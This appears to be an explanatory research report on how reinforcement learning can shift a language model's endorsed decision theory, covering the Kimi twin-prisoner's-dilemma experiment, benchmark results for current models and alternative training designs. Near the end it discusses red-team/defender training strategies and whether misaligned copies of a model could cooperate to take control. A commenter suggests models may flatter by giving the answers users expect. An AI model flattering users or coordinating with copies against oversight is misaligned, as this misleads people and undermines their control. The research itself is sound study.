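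On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers switched from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. One more switched to CDT after matching neither theory. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 were about problems with a predictor, 8 about problems with several parties, 3 about stag hunts (games in which cooperating is the better choice only if others cooperate too), and 3 about abstract questions.

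These results are good evidence that rewarding a kind of behaviour can change which theory a model endorses, but they don't show that Kimi became a consistent causal decision theorist. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before. But when asked whether the forum LessWrong, where support for one-boxing is strong, recommends irrational behaviour in that same game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. When asked whether it agreed more with EDT or CDT, given that one-boxing was far more popular among LessWrong users, it favoured CDT in 25.4% of answers, up from 11.8% before training.

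The researchers checked whether Kimi's preference had changed because training confused it or made it hostile to LessWrong. Training hadn't simply confused Kimi, which still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, a very slight decline at most. In an earlier trial run, Kimi had justified its new preference by dismissing LessWrong users as amateurs, but untrained Kimi made similar remarks when it happened to favour CDT. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 compare passages without being told their source. After accounting for which theory each answer chose, they found no clear effect of training on tone.

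All these comparisons are between Kimi before and after the same training. A second run that used the same prompts but rewarded cooperation would help show how much of the change came from rewarding defection and how much from repeatedly reasoning about such games. The prompts may also have influenced the result, because several told Kimi that its choice had no causal effect on its copy's choice, which encourages causal reasoning.

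The researchers claim to show only that the effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment to make it easy to observe. Companies are unlikely to train their products on such obvious twin prisoner's dilemmas, and the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier in ordinary multi-agent training. But companies may run far more than 70 steps of such training. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

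### What current models choose and endorse

So far, more capable models have moved away from CDT. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 samples when asked the same open question. Even untrained Kimi mostly chose FDT or UDT over EDT when it didn't name CDT.

Anthropic has begun to report on the decision theory of its Claude models, with sections in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and in the later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the earlier card, Anthropic's results show that how often a model gives EDT's answer to DTBench's attitude questions rises almost linearly with its score on the capability questions. The capability questions are becoming too easy to separate the best models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Fable 5 gets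 98% of them right.

Few of the attitude questions separate EDT from FDT, so an answer that agrees with EDT usually agrees with FDT too. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT, and some readers concluded that the trend is really towards FDT. One of the benchmark's developers looked at the questions where Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT and set aside those that also tested something else, which left 17. In 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing, so Opus 4.7 was departing from both. Only 2 were cases where an updateless agent would choose differently from an ordinary EDT agent. These departures don't suggest that the model was following FDT. The developers hope to add more questions that separate updateless agents from others.

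What a model says it would do may also differ from what it does when its choice has consequences. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suspects that models give the answer people expect, since anyone who brings up FDT probably favors it. That would explain less about the answers to the open question, which didn't mention any theory. Still, a quiz answer has no consequences for the model, so a test with real payoffs would be more informative.

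Stronger models endorse CDT less, which may seem odd if reinforcement learning favours it. One of the benchmark's developers takes this as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. Models may also have picked up their preference from their training text. Neither explanation involves exploitation, and nothing in these measurements suggests that models turned against CDT because they had been exploited.

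### Rewarding the individual or the group

Developers who want copies to work together can reward each answer by the pair's total payoff instead of its own. With the smaller temptation, two cooperators earn 2 between them, a mixed pair earns 1, and two defectors earn nothing. For the group of 16 in which 8 cooperate, the two methods give these average scores:

| What earns the reward | Cooperator scores | Defector scores | Training reinforces |
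|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's own payoff | −0.07 | 1.07 | Defection |
| The pair's total payoff | 1.47 | 0.53 | Cooperation |

Rewarding the total therefore trains models to cooperate instead of defect, but it may not move them away from CDT. Cooperating lowers one instance's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it adds 1 to the total whatever the other does. A CDT agent that cares about the total will cooperate for that reason, without having to give up CDT. A commenter on the experiment expects such training to push models away from CDT anyway, because the arguments they already know for cooperating with a copy come mostly from EDT, FDT and UDT. That is plausible, since Kimi seems to have connected defecting with CDT. Someone could test it by rewarding the total and asking Kimi the same questions again.

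The two methods also lead to different results in the prompts with the larger temptation. There, a mixed pair earns 10 − 1 = 9 in total, while two cooperators earn 2. If a share p of answers are cooperative, the pair's total averages 2p + 9(1 − p) when a given copy cooperates and 9p when it defects. These are equal when p is 9/16, so training on the total leads to about 56% cooperation. That is also the best policy for all the copies to share, since each then averages about 2.53, compared with 1 if they always cooperate. Training on individual payoffs leads all the copies to defect and earn nothing.

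Developers can also train a model by comparing whole policies. In "evolution strategies", they make many slightly altered versions of a model and shift it towards the versions that scored best. If each version plays against exact copies of itself, one that cooperates more often also meets more cooperation, the kind of correlation Skyrms studied. Bell and colleagues point to earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies, rather than actions, converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For simple Newcomb-like problems, it implements a cautious agent that judges its options by lower bounds on their expected rewards.

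One commenter imagines starting with several different models, which become more common if their copies earn more together. Cooperative models would then spread, even if each model's own training still favoured defection. The commenter left open which effect would be stronger. Competition between companies may work more like this selection between models than like Kimi's training.

### Whether developers could override the effect

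Developers also influence a model's behaviour by choosing who grades it. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score it receives from an overseer, and finds that its behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to evaluate its actions. If the overseer hasn't seen inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and scores each action as EDT would, one-boxing gets the higher score. Even a CDT agent would then take one box, because its choice causes the score. But if the overseer has looked inside, the choice no longer gives it evidence about the contents, and two-boxing scores higher.

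The Kimi researchers suggest that one team should try to make training produce sympathy for CDT in more realistic settings, while a second team tries to prevent it. The second team could teach the model to choose the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow. The model would then always cooperate in the prompts with the smaller temptation, so training would have no defecting answers to reinforce.

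The attackers could respond by raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 4. The best shared policy is then to cooperate 75% of the time, which a model can't do reliably without a good way to randomise. Some answers will defect and score higher, and training will reinforce them until the model always defects. The researchers consider it dangerous to teach the model to randomise internally, but the defenders could give it a random-number tool instead. As long as every answer obeys the number, there are no disobedient answers for training to reinforce.

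Alternatively, developers could tell the model to use CDT during this training, hoping it will stop when they remove the instruction. The researchers warn that this could backfire if the instruction produces enough causal reasoning for the training to reinforce. They also think developers might easily override any favorable view of CDT by training directly for the attitudes they want.

It isn't obvious which attitudes those should be. The researchers note that CDT might make it harder for misaligned copies of a model to carry out some plans for taking control. But agents who follow it may be more likely to fight turf wars with one another and to miss ways of cooperating that prevent much worse outcomes. One commenter expects companies to deal with the turf wars anyway, because customers want AI systems that work well together. Another replied that commercial incentives would only produce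 son of CDT, the successor that a CDT agent would build for itself.
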